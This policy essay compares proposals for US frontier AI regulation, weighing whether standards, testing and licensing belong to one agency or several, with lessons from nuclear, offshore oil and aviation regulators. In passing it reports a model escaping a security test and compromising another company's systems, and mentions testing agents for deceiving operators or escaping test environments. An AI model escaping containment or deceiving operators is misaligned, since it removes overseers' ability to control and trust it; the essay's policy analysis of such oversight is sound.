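### A separate body for each function

In a Brookings Institution essay, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose dividing the work among three kinds of body. A neutral technical agency such as NIST would set standards after hearing from industry, academics and civil society. Approved independent auditors would check whether developers meet them. A government body would then license each frontier model based on the audits. The standards would cover only cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control, at least at first.

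Under this plan, auditors would not have to defend standards they had written themselves, and NIST would gain no power to impose penalties. An audit would count as approved if the government did not act within a set time, much as companies may complete a merger once the antitrust waiting period expires. The deadline would protect developers from delays, but an understaffed office would license models by default whenever it missed the deadline.

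Beier and MacCarthy don't say which body should issue the licences. If it were another part of Commerce, the same Secretary would oversee both the standards and the licences, so the two functions would not be very separate. Beier and MacCarthy worry more about powers outside the scheme, such as export controls. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company responded by temporarily disabling its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal. They argue that a new statute would achieve little if officials could still use export controls to stop a model on their own criteria. They want Congress to require export control decisions to follow the same standards as the rest of the regime.

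Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would separate the functions within the Commerce Department. He supports the July FRONTIER Act and would have CAISI develop measurement methods for government and industry to share, while "other officials remain responsible for licensing and enforcement". One of his reasons, that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate, isn't persuasive, because a statute could grant that authority. The better reason is that developers are more likely to adopt a test voluntarily if they regard the people who wrote it as scientists.

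King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, though not necessarily through the FRONTIER Act. But the July bill has no provision for sending CAISI's measurements to the officials who license assessors. An Under Secretary could ask for the measurements, or could let each IVO choose its own methods and never compare them with CAISI's.

### Risks and powers in other departments

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put testing in the Energy Department. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the department 90 days to set up an evaluation program for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and architectural details. Testing would be standardised and classified,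 and testers as skilled as a sophisticated adversary would try to break each system's safeguards. The department would also arrange classified third-party assessments where feasible.

The bill would bar developers from deploying a covered system without taking part in the program, with daily fines for violations. But a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did terribly in the tests, because the program sets no standard the model must meet. Instead, the Energy Secretary would report to Congress within 360 days, recommending standards, licensing requirements and perhaps a new agency to run them. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

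This sequence makes sense if nobody yet knows what the standards should require. It keeps the evaluators out of rule-writing and gives Congress evidence before it legislates. But the public would depend on developers' restraint until Congress acted a second time. The argument from expertise also doesn't cover everything in the bill. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes threats to critical infrastructure and deception by AI systems, but also significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets, three subjects on which nuclear laboratories have no special knowledge.

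Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would move a single power from the regulator to another body. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

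Homeland Security officials could order a shutdown without admitting a mistake of their own, because they wouldn't have licensed the assessor or accepted the framework. But they might have only hours to decide about a model they had never tested, using evidence from somebody else.

The bill also clashes with the FRONTIER Act, which other House members introduced on the same day. That bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders and make them the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage. In the worst cases of lost control, the FRONTIER Act would therefore forbid Homeland Security from taking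 the action that the other bill assigns to it. Congress could give this role to either department, but it couldn't sensibly enact both bills as written.

Several departments could also share the work of setting standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies have six months to jointly define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched each model's risk.

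The framework is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. Each scale covers one family of hazards, and one department is responsible for it. An AI model may be harmless in biology and dangerous in cybersecurity, so several departments would have to agree on how to classify it. The framework does not designate an agency to settle disagreements.

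### A private regulator with a federal overseer

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, and its members' fees fund this work. Firms that deal with the public generally have to be members. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

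Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the developers the body would oversee. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the funding, so that the body could afford top researchers and the computing power for large-scale tests. The body would decide which models are frontier models by their benchmark scores, so a more efficient model that used less computation would still be covered if it scored high enough.

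Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its assessments worked, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would design the tests and run those relevant to national security with federal agencies and the National Laboratories. It might update the tests quarterly, and would eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

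The administration was already considering something close to this. According to Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Under the plan, Wall Street firms, which were worried about AI's cyber risks, would join the AI companies in setting safety standards. The article's unnamed sources stressed that the plan could change. Nobody had settled what the regulator would test, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

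The SEC's role is the weakest part of the analogy. Its staff can judge a FINRA rule because they know securities markets, but they have no comparable knowledge of how to test a model for biological risk. They would therefore tend to approve the private regulator's work without being able to evaluate it. The SEC's existing dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic were also limited, because both companies were still privately held when the plan emerged.

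This design would also do little to separate the functions. Hassabis's body would decide who is covered, write the tests and help to run them. FINRA likewise makes rules and enforces them. The federal overseer would add a second review, but the people who wrote a weak test would still work alongside those who used it to judge models.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, address this problem directly. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Kat Duffy works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published the essay. They accept that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but would separate three activities from the start and fund them separately:

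- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for them.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for testing. Developers could pay for this through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already maintains AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of public-interest work should do it, perhaps pairing RAND's experience of classified research with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

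Nguyen and colleagues' main worry about industry funding comes from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid agencies to rate them, and the crisis destroyed much of the public's trust in the ratings. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public governors a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues object that these governors' interests can shift over time, until the majority no longer protects the public.

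The essay also raises a security problem that FINRA has never faced. An AI evaluation may show exactly how to carry out an attack, whereas a brokerage examination doesn't produce information with national security value. A body with early access to every leading lab's models would be a prime target for spies. The essay therefore proposes a small group of cleared intelligence officials who would inform the design of tests without writing them. It also proposes three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

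Separate funding would remove the most obvious conflict, but not all of them. Whoever pays for the testing equipment can influence which tests are cheap and convenient to run, and evaluators tend to run those. The essay is also less clear about how the evaluators would be funded than about how the specifications would be. It proposes that developers make multiyear financial commitments tied to model access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw its money or its access. That would protect evaluators from retaliation over a bad result, although companies would presumably still be paying for part of the system that evaluates them.

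### Who may decide that a framework is good enough

The United States has separated these functions in company auditing for more than two decades. A private board writes the accounting standards, and companies hire private firms to audit their accounts against those standards. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to regulate the auditors. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards for how they do audits, inspects their work and disciplines them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget.

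In any system of private assessors, the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner. The PCAOB arrangement deals with this problem, but it has always been open to dispute. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the provision did not survive in the Senate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

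Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. AI assessors also have far less to check against than an accountant who can compare a balance sheet with detailed rules, especially when deciding whether a safety framework is adequate.

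The July FRONTIER Act would nonetheless let private IVOs make that decision for the largest developers. King defends this by arguing that technical standards written into law would soon become outdated, while assessors could adjust their methods as models changed. He expects licensed work to attract former lab engineers, insurance specialists and staff from AI safety institutes around the world. He traces the idea to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. In their proposal, government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

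King argues that IVOs would do careful work because no developer wants an assessor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That may be true, but a developer may also prefer a lenient assessor. The threat of losing a licence, which King also cites, would have to outweigh that preference. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. These reports could reveal slipping standards, but only after developers had relied on the weak assessments.

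ARI accepts private help with compliance assurance but would never delegate judgments of adequacy. It thinks the government may eventually run short of examiners because there is too much work, not because its staff lack competence. Even then, federal examiners would inspect the IVOs' work, as the PCAOB inspects auditors, and settle disagreements between IVOs. Developers would pay IVOs through a fund run by the regulator. IVOs would rotate between clients, and the share of their revenue that could come from any one developer would be capped. They could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same risks, but would lose it once their own examinations became the main safeguard.

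This dispute comes partly from two different meanings of adequacy. ARI's federal examiners would check whether a framework meets the current minimum federal standards. Under the July bill, an IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Specialists can estimate the chance that a model will help somebody kill thousands of people, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance the public should accept in return for benefits such as better medicines.

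Congress could answer ARI's main objection and keep much of the flexibility King wants by setting the level of risk the public will tolerate, or having a federal official set it, and leaving the choice of tests to the assessors. IVOs would then apply a public judgement about acceptable risk rather than their own. The July text leaves that level open, so I think ARI has the stronger argument about the text as written. In September ARI joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking Senate leaders for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter doesn't specify whether a private auditor may judge adequacy.

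### The constitutional limit on private regulators

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't simply give regulatory power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. Courts have since asked whether the private body is truly subordinate to a government agency.

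*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) applied it to the body that Hassabis and the Treasury took as their model. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage, through an expedited proceeding for allegedly breaching an earlier order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. Because a brokerage generally has to belong to FINRA to do business, Alpine might have closed before any government official considered its case.

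The federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed, but it allowed the proceeding to continue. The ruling was preliminary and did not resolve Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA's structure. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

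That same year the Supreme Court showed how a private body can stay within the limit. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld the role of a private company that helps run a federal telecommunications fund. The company makes financial projections, but the Federal Communications Commission decides what carriers must pay.

For frontier AI, the risk is greatest where a private decision alone could keep a model off the market. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan raises little difficulty because a developer could decline to take part, but in the mandatory stage a failed assessment would bar the model from the United States. A court could well compare that to expelling a brokerage, unless a federal agency had to review the refusal before it took effect. That review would have to be quick and competent, which is another reason to doubt that the SEC is the right overseer.

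The July FRONTIER Act is safer on this point because only the Secretary, not an IVO, can order a developer to stop. ARI's blueprint also lets only the government impose binding consequences. The doctrine therefore leaves open whether private assessors may judge adequacy, and mainly requires that a government official be able to overrule them before their judgement binds anyone.

Making the body more public brings other constraints. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the parties agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes, although its statute calls it a private corporation. The Supreme Court struck down the rules that made its members unusually hard to remove. If federal officials appoint the new body's board, courts could strike down similar protections for its members, and the body might lose some of the independence that made the private form attractive.

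### Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, combined several of these ideas in a framework she released on 7 October 2026. It has six principles and no legislative text. NIST would write enforceable standards in coordination with other federal agencies, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards.

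Testing would be continuous, and the government would share the work with outside experts. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide explained that the split would depend on the subject of the test. Tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. A third party might be better placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

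This gives outsiders a larger role than Cantwell described in July, when she said that the National Laboratories and other federal experts must take the lead. The change fits the evidence about who has the relevant knowledge. The government holds the classified facts about weapons, while much of the research on deceptive models has come from companies and independent laboratories. These areas will sometimes overlap, since a model may escape from its test environment by breaking into other computers, a subject the NSA knows a great deal about.

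The limit in *Alpine* would also apply to the audit requirement. If a private auditor's refusal kept a model from release, a federal body would have to be able to review the refusal before it took effect. The framework doesn't specify which body would do this or how enforcement would work. The aide told Roll Call that the enforcement details would emerge as the framework became a bill, and that civil or criminal penalties were possible.

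Cantwell may soon be able to write that bill. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues, and she has chaired the committee before. An earlier bill she co-sponsored with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would have written CAISI into law and had it develop voluntary testing standards.

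## Whether one agency can hold all three functions without bias

The first disagreement between supporters of a single authority and supporters of several bodies is over whether an agency with all three functions can judge the industry and its own work without bias. Three pressures could distort its judgement.

An agency that also promotes an industry has a reason to be lenient with it, since a strict ruling may reduce the sales or investment that the agency is supposed to increase. An agency that wrote a standard has a reason to defend it. An agency's political superiors may also want a particular answer, whatever its staff have found.

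Congress can move the job of promoting the industry to another department, and it can have outsiders judge whether the standards work so that the agency isn't judging its own. Neither step does much about a President who can direct both bodies. Because these sources of bias have different remedies, a past disaster that shows the harm of promotion isn't evidence that standard-setters and testers need separate agencies.

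### Why splitting the evidence can deter collusion

Economists have studied a cruder problem, in which officials hide evidence in return for a bribe or another favour, such as the prospect of a well-paid job, from the company they oversee. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators can leave each less room to strike such a deal.

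A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a developer wants to hide that its model crossed a danger threshold in testing and that its staff skipped a safeguard the company had promised. The developer gains $100 million if neither fact comes out, $30 million if one does, and nothing if both do.

If a single agency finds both facts, its silence is worth $100 million to the developer. To keep the officials honest, Congress would have to make reporting worth at least that much to them, through pay, promotion or reputation.

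Now suppose one agency tests the model, another inspects the company, and they don't share their findings. An official at the testing agency knows about the threshold but not whether the inspectors have found the skipped safeguard. If they have, and they report it, hiding the test result raises the developer's gain from zero to $30 million. If they haven't, hiding the test result adds $70 million, raising the gain from $30 million to $100 million. The official can't tell which is true, so can count on the developer to pay only $30 million. An inspector who has found the skipped safeguard is in the same position. Congress therefore has to make honesty worth $30 million to each agency, or $60 million in all, instead of $100 million.

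The result depends on several assumptions. Laffont and Martimort assume, for instance, that officials make only "safe" offers, which the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, an official could instead gamble by demanding $70 million, and could still report the finding and collect the reward if the developer refused. That would pay better than the safe offer unless a refusal carried some risk for the official, such as exposure. The risk is real when an official asks for a bribe, but much smaller when the official silently hopes for a job in return.

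The two agencies must also keep their findings from each other until they have reported. If they pool the evidence first, they can bargain as one regulator. The protection in the model depends on neither agency knowing what the other has found, so it is hard to combine with close cooperation. Separation would also not reduce the rewards needed if each secret were worth $50 million regardless of the other, since the total would be $100 million with either one agency or two.

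In a related model, Martimort (1999, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*) found that a second regulator reduces the profit a firm can make from its private information but makes the outcome less efficient.

The example divides assurance between testing models and inspecting companies. If NIST wrote the standards and a second agency gathered all the evidence, that agency could still hide everything. The example is therefore a better argument for two sets of examiners than for giving each function its own agency. It also has little bearing on honest officials who believe in the standard they wrote.

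### When the regulator also promotes the industry

Nuclear power is the usual example of a conflict between promotion and safety. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts said they doubted the emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the commission of playing down these doubts. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspecting reactors in January 1975, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over development.

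In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC, which had inherited its staff. It also found that a valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and that nobody had properly warned other operators. Splitting the AEC had removed a real conflict from the law, but it didn't quickly change how the regulators thought. The missed warning was a failure to use information that the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer already had, and it had little to do with promotion.

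The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, regulate their safety and collect the government's revenue from them. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another regulated safety, and a third office collected revenue. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) pointed out that the decision implied that separating these functions earlier would have made the accident less likely.

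The investigations only partly support that view. An Interior Department board found in September 2010 that the emphasis on developing oil and gas might have come at the expense of protecting the environment. But the national commission on the spill called "failure of industry management" the "clear root cause", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). The Union of Concerned Scientists also blamed the industry's long exploitation of a weak regulator.

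The new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement didn't fix the weaknesses that investigators had found at MMS. More than four years after the bureau was created, *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the agency still investigated accidents under policies written before Deepwater Horizon and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) reported that the bureau was struggling with a plan to direct inspections to the riskiest facilities.

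Other assessments were more favorable. According to *Differing views on BSEE performance* (Bailey, 2017), the National Academy of Public Administration focused on the bureau's successes in a report that same month. The Oil & Gas Journal reported that GAO's Frank Rusco told a congressional subcommittee that the bureau had made much progress since its formation.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum recombined the offshore leasing and safety bureaus, which had been split after the Deepwater Horizon spill. In the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that the spill's root causes were mainly failures by companies, and that the two bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems. The energy lawyer Jim Noe saw the merger as a long-discussed efficiency measure rather than a response to pressure from oil companies, according to Holland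 & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026). Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported that officials who had investigated the regulators after the spill warned that the merger could harm safety oversight. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* stressed that the spill commission had found dangerous conflicts of interest in combining leasing with safety.

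Burgum's point about company failures is inconclusive, because a safety regulator exists to catch such failures. GAO's findings are the stronger evidence against the split as a remedy, since poor procedures and missing enforcement criteria persisted after it. Burgum still left revenue collection in its separate office, expressly to avoid conflicts of interest, so he reversed only part of the 2010 reasoning.

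Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested the belief that conflicting missions make regulators fail. Using performance data on a broad set of federal agencies, he found that regulators with other major duties did perform worse. But he also concluded, partly from a close study of the Minerals Management Service, that combining duties can still be better than dividing them when the tasks need a lot of coordination. In *Reform in Real Time*, he noted that reformers before the Deepwater Horizon spill had wanted to streamline offshore management and perhaps put all of it in one body.

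Carrigan's comparison has limits as evidence about AI. Congress doesn't assign duties at random, so the agencies with several missions may simply have harder jobs. He also studied regulators that had non-regulatory work, such as collecting revenue. Neither his comparison nor the two break-ups tests whether standards and assurance need separate agencies. The NRC writes nuclear rules and inspects reactors, and the offshore safety bureau wrote standards and inspected rigs.

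### When somebody else checks the regulator

Aviation comes closer to testing that question. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began investigating accidents in 1967 but depended on the Transportation Department for money and administrative support. That department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules the board often had to criticise. Congress took the board out of the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that no agency could do this work properly unless it was entirely separate from the agencies it judged.

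The board had been able to criticise before then. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the board recommended design changes. The FAA let the manufacturer run a voluntary repair programme instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the same fault brought down another DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. The investigators had correctly identified the problem while working inside the department, but they couldn't make the FAA act on it.

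Independence didn't give them that power either, as the board still only makes recommendations. But independence did make it routine for the board to criticize the FAA bluntly in public. After a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, the board named the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds among the causes. The board had asked for these changes after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA didn't order them until 1998.

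This is the best historical evidence for letting outsiders judge whether a standard works. It doesn't prove that the 1974 move made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The board also investigates accidents after they happen, whereas adequacy assurance for AI is meant to find weak standards before anyone is hurt.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows a different failure. The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, and from 2009 those at Boeing reported to Boeing managers. While developing the MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. It later made the software more powerful without fully explaining the change to the FAA's specialists. Crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

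Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had not passed safety concerns to the FAA. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other matters at Boeing's request. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

The problem arose because the people checking the aircraft worked for its manufacturer and the FAA relied on them too heavily. It did not come from having standards and assurance in one agency, or from a legal duty to promote aviation, which Congress had removed from the FAA's mission in 1996, after the ValuJet crash. An IVO that depends on a developer for most of its income could have a milder version of the same conflict, whether it answers to one federal agency or three.

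The NTSB again helped find the fault in the standard, telling the FAA in September 2019 that certification of the Boeing 737 MAX had relied on unrealistic assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to several alarms at once. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and prohibited their managers from interfering. But after a panel blew out of a new MAX in January 2024, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers and cited ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

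### The same test applied to Commerce

Commerce has a conflict like the AEC's. Its International Trade Administration helps American companies sell abroad. In July 2025 President Trump also ordered the department to set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. A Commerce Secretary might therefore have to decide whether to block a model on which a large export deal depended.

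The July FRONTIER Act would partly separate the two jobs by having different officials regulate developers and promote exports. But the Secretary would supervise both groups and appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. Interior had a similar arrangement after 2011, with separate bureaus under one Secretary. Japan's nuclear regulator likewise belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power until the Fukushima disaster of 2011, after which Japan created a new regulator outside that ministry.

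The department's chip export controls have given it experience of restricting companies that it also wants to help, but recent practice is not entirely reassuring. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. A decision that was supposed to be based on national security had also become a source of revenue, which is close to the conflict that Salazar wanted to remove from MMS.

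Commerce's mission to promote trade is a reason to doubt that it could hold all three functions without bias, but not a reason to reject a single agency. Congress could avoid this conflict by giving all three functions to an agency with no trade mission. Dividing them between two Commerce offices would not remove the conflict.

A single authority would be prone to defending its own standards wherever it sat in government. The July bill's IVOs would bring in an outside opinion, but an IVO that reported a weak federal requirement would be criticising the office that approved its methods and could revoke its licence. The aviation record suggests a simple safeguard, which is to let someone who needs nothing from that office publish a judgement on its standards.

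### What division protects when the President directs every agency

Congress used to protect some regulators from political direction by creating commissions whose members the President could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court largely removed that option. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6–3 that the law protecting her was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protections.

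Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. That includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. The President could almost certainly remove the members of an AI commission with any of these powers at will. In a separate case on the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their removal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) attributes that exception to the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack.

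The ruling changes little for a regulator inside Commerce, because the President could already control its leaders. It weakens a divided design more if that design relies on an independent commission. Roberts also supplied an argument for consolidation, quoting an earlier opinion: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability."

The Court left some room for bodies that only investigate and inform, and the NTSB seemed to fit because it can't write safety rules for the industries it investigates. Its members had little reason to fear for their jobs until May 2025, when President Trump fired the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown. Fortune (2025) reported that experts couldn't remember anyone being fired from the board before. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Trump had also fired Todd Inman, a Republican member. The board's website then listed three members, and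 the Senate had just confirmed an airline executive as the fourth.

On 31 October 2026 a federal district judge dismissed Brown's lawsuit, holding that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress can't shield them from removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Unless a higher court disagrees, a President can fire the members of the agency that is the best example of separation working.

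Dividing the functions still offers some protection. Whoever is President, testers in the Energy Department don't have to defend a standard that Commerce officials wrote. A President who wants to suppress a finding must also get more people to cooperate, any of whom may object, resign or tell Congress. But a determined President can still replace the heads of both agencies or order them to agree on a conclusion.

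The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress probably still has, such as requiring Senate confirmation for more officials or designing a commission that can't act without a quorum or a supermajority. If each party held some of the seats, a supermajority rule could force the President's appointees to win over a member of the other party. These rules would restrain a President who wanted to punish a developer unfairly. They would do much less to restrain one who wanted no regulation, since he could fire enough members to leave the commission unable to act. They could also delay an emergency order that was needed within hours.

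Congress could put part of the work beyond the President's direct control by keeping it in the legislative branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, so long as they exercise no executive power. GAO already works for Congress, which could send it the incident reports and adequacy findings and ask it to assess whether the federal standards work. GAO couldn't change a standard or stop a model, but it could publish its judgement even if the Commerce Secretary disliked it.

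### Whether internal separation can do the same work

Defenders of a single authority can reply that Congress can separate people with conflicting jobs within one agency. The Administrative Procedure Act generally bars agency officials who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it. After the 2008 financial crisis, as Carrigan recounts, Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a dedicated vice chair for it. Congress also set up a consumer protection bureau inside the Federal Reserve under its own presidential appointee.

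A frontier AI statute could likewise give the staff who assess whether standards are adequate their own chief and budget, and let them publish findings without the standard-setters' approval. The standard-setters would have to answer each criticism in writing by a deadline, just as the Transportation Secretary has 90 days to respond to a National Transportation Safety Board recommendation. This would directly address the standard-setters' tendency to defend their own work, and the assessors could still explain their findings to them in person.

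Such barriers are weak if managers can remove them. In 2011 the new offshore safety bureau had its environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers couldn't push environmental concerns aside. In February 2015 the bureau put the staff back under the regional directors, and GAO found no explanation for the change in the bureau's planning documents. The larger break-up of MMS was also made by a Secretary's order, and another Secretary's order reversed much of it. Congress split up the AEC and made the NTSB independent by statute, and both changes have lasted for half a century. A barrier inside Commerce would also need to be set in statute.

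Carrigan found that separating functions within an agency helps it manage conflicting goals but can make it harder to gain the benefits of close contact. Those benefits are a large part of the case for a single authority.

Congress could also limit bias by writing the criteria for decisions into law. For example, the law could require the regulator to tighten a requirement within a fixed time after two assessments show that a compliant model is dangerous. The President may fire an official but can't lawfully order one to ignore a statute.

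Courts are better at enforcing such criteria against strict regulators than against lenient ones. A developer whose model the government has blocked can usually sue. A member of the public who thinks the government has let a dangerous model through may be unable to show the personal injury that federal courts require. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have also presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A clear duty with a deadline would make leniency easier to challenge, but it wouldn't remove these obstacles.

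*Slaughter* may also have weakened the job protections that internal separation relies on. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents protect them. If courts read the ruling that broadly, assessors inside Commerce would be no safer from political pressure than the head of a separate agency.

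Separating the functions within one agency could therefore provide most of the protection that a second agency would against officials defending their own work, provided that Congress wrote the separation into law and let the assessors publish their findings. It would do much less to prevent bias towards promoting the industry, because the same Secretary would still be responsible for both exports and safety. Neither arrangement would give strong protection from presidential pressure.

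### The evidence that would settle it

AI disasters will hopefully be too rare to show which design works better. Congress could learn more by having two teams, one from the office that wrote the standards and one from outside it, assess the same safety frameworks without seeing each other's conclusions. If the in-house team repeatedly approved weak thresholds that the outside team rejected, and later tests showed the outside team was right, a separate assessor would be worth its cost. If both teams made similar mistakes, the concern that an office will defend its own standards would be a poor reason to create another agency.

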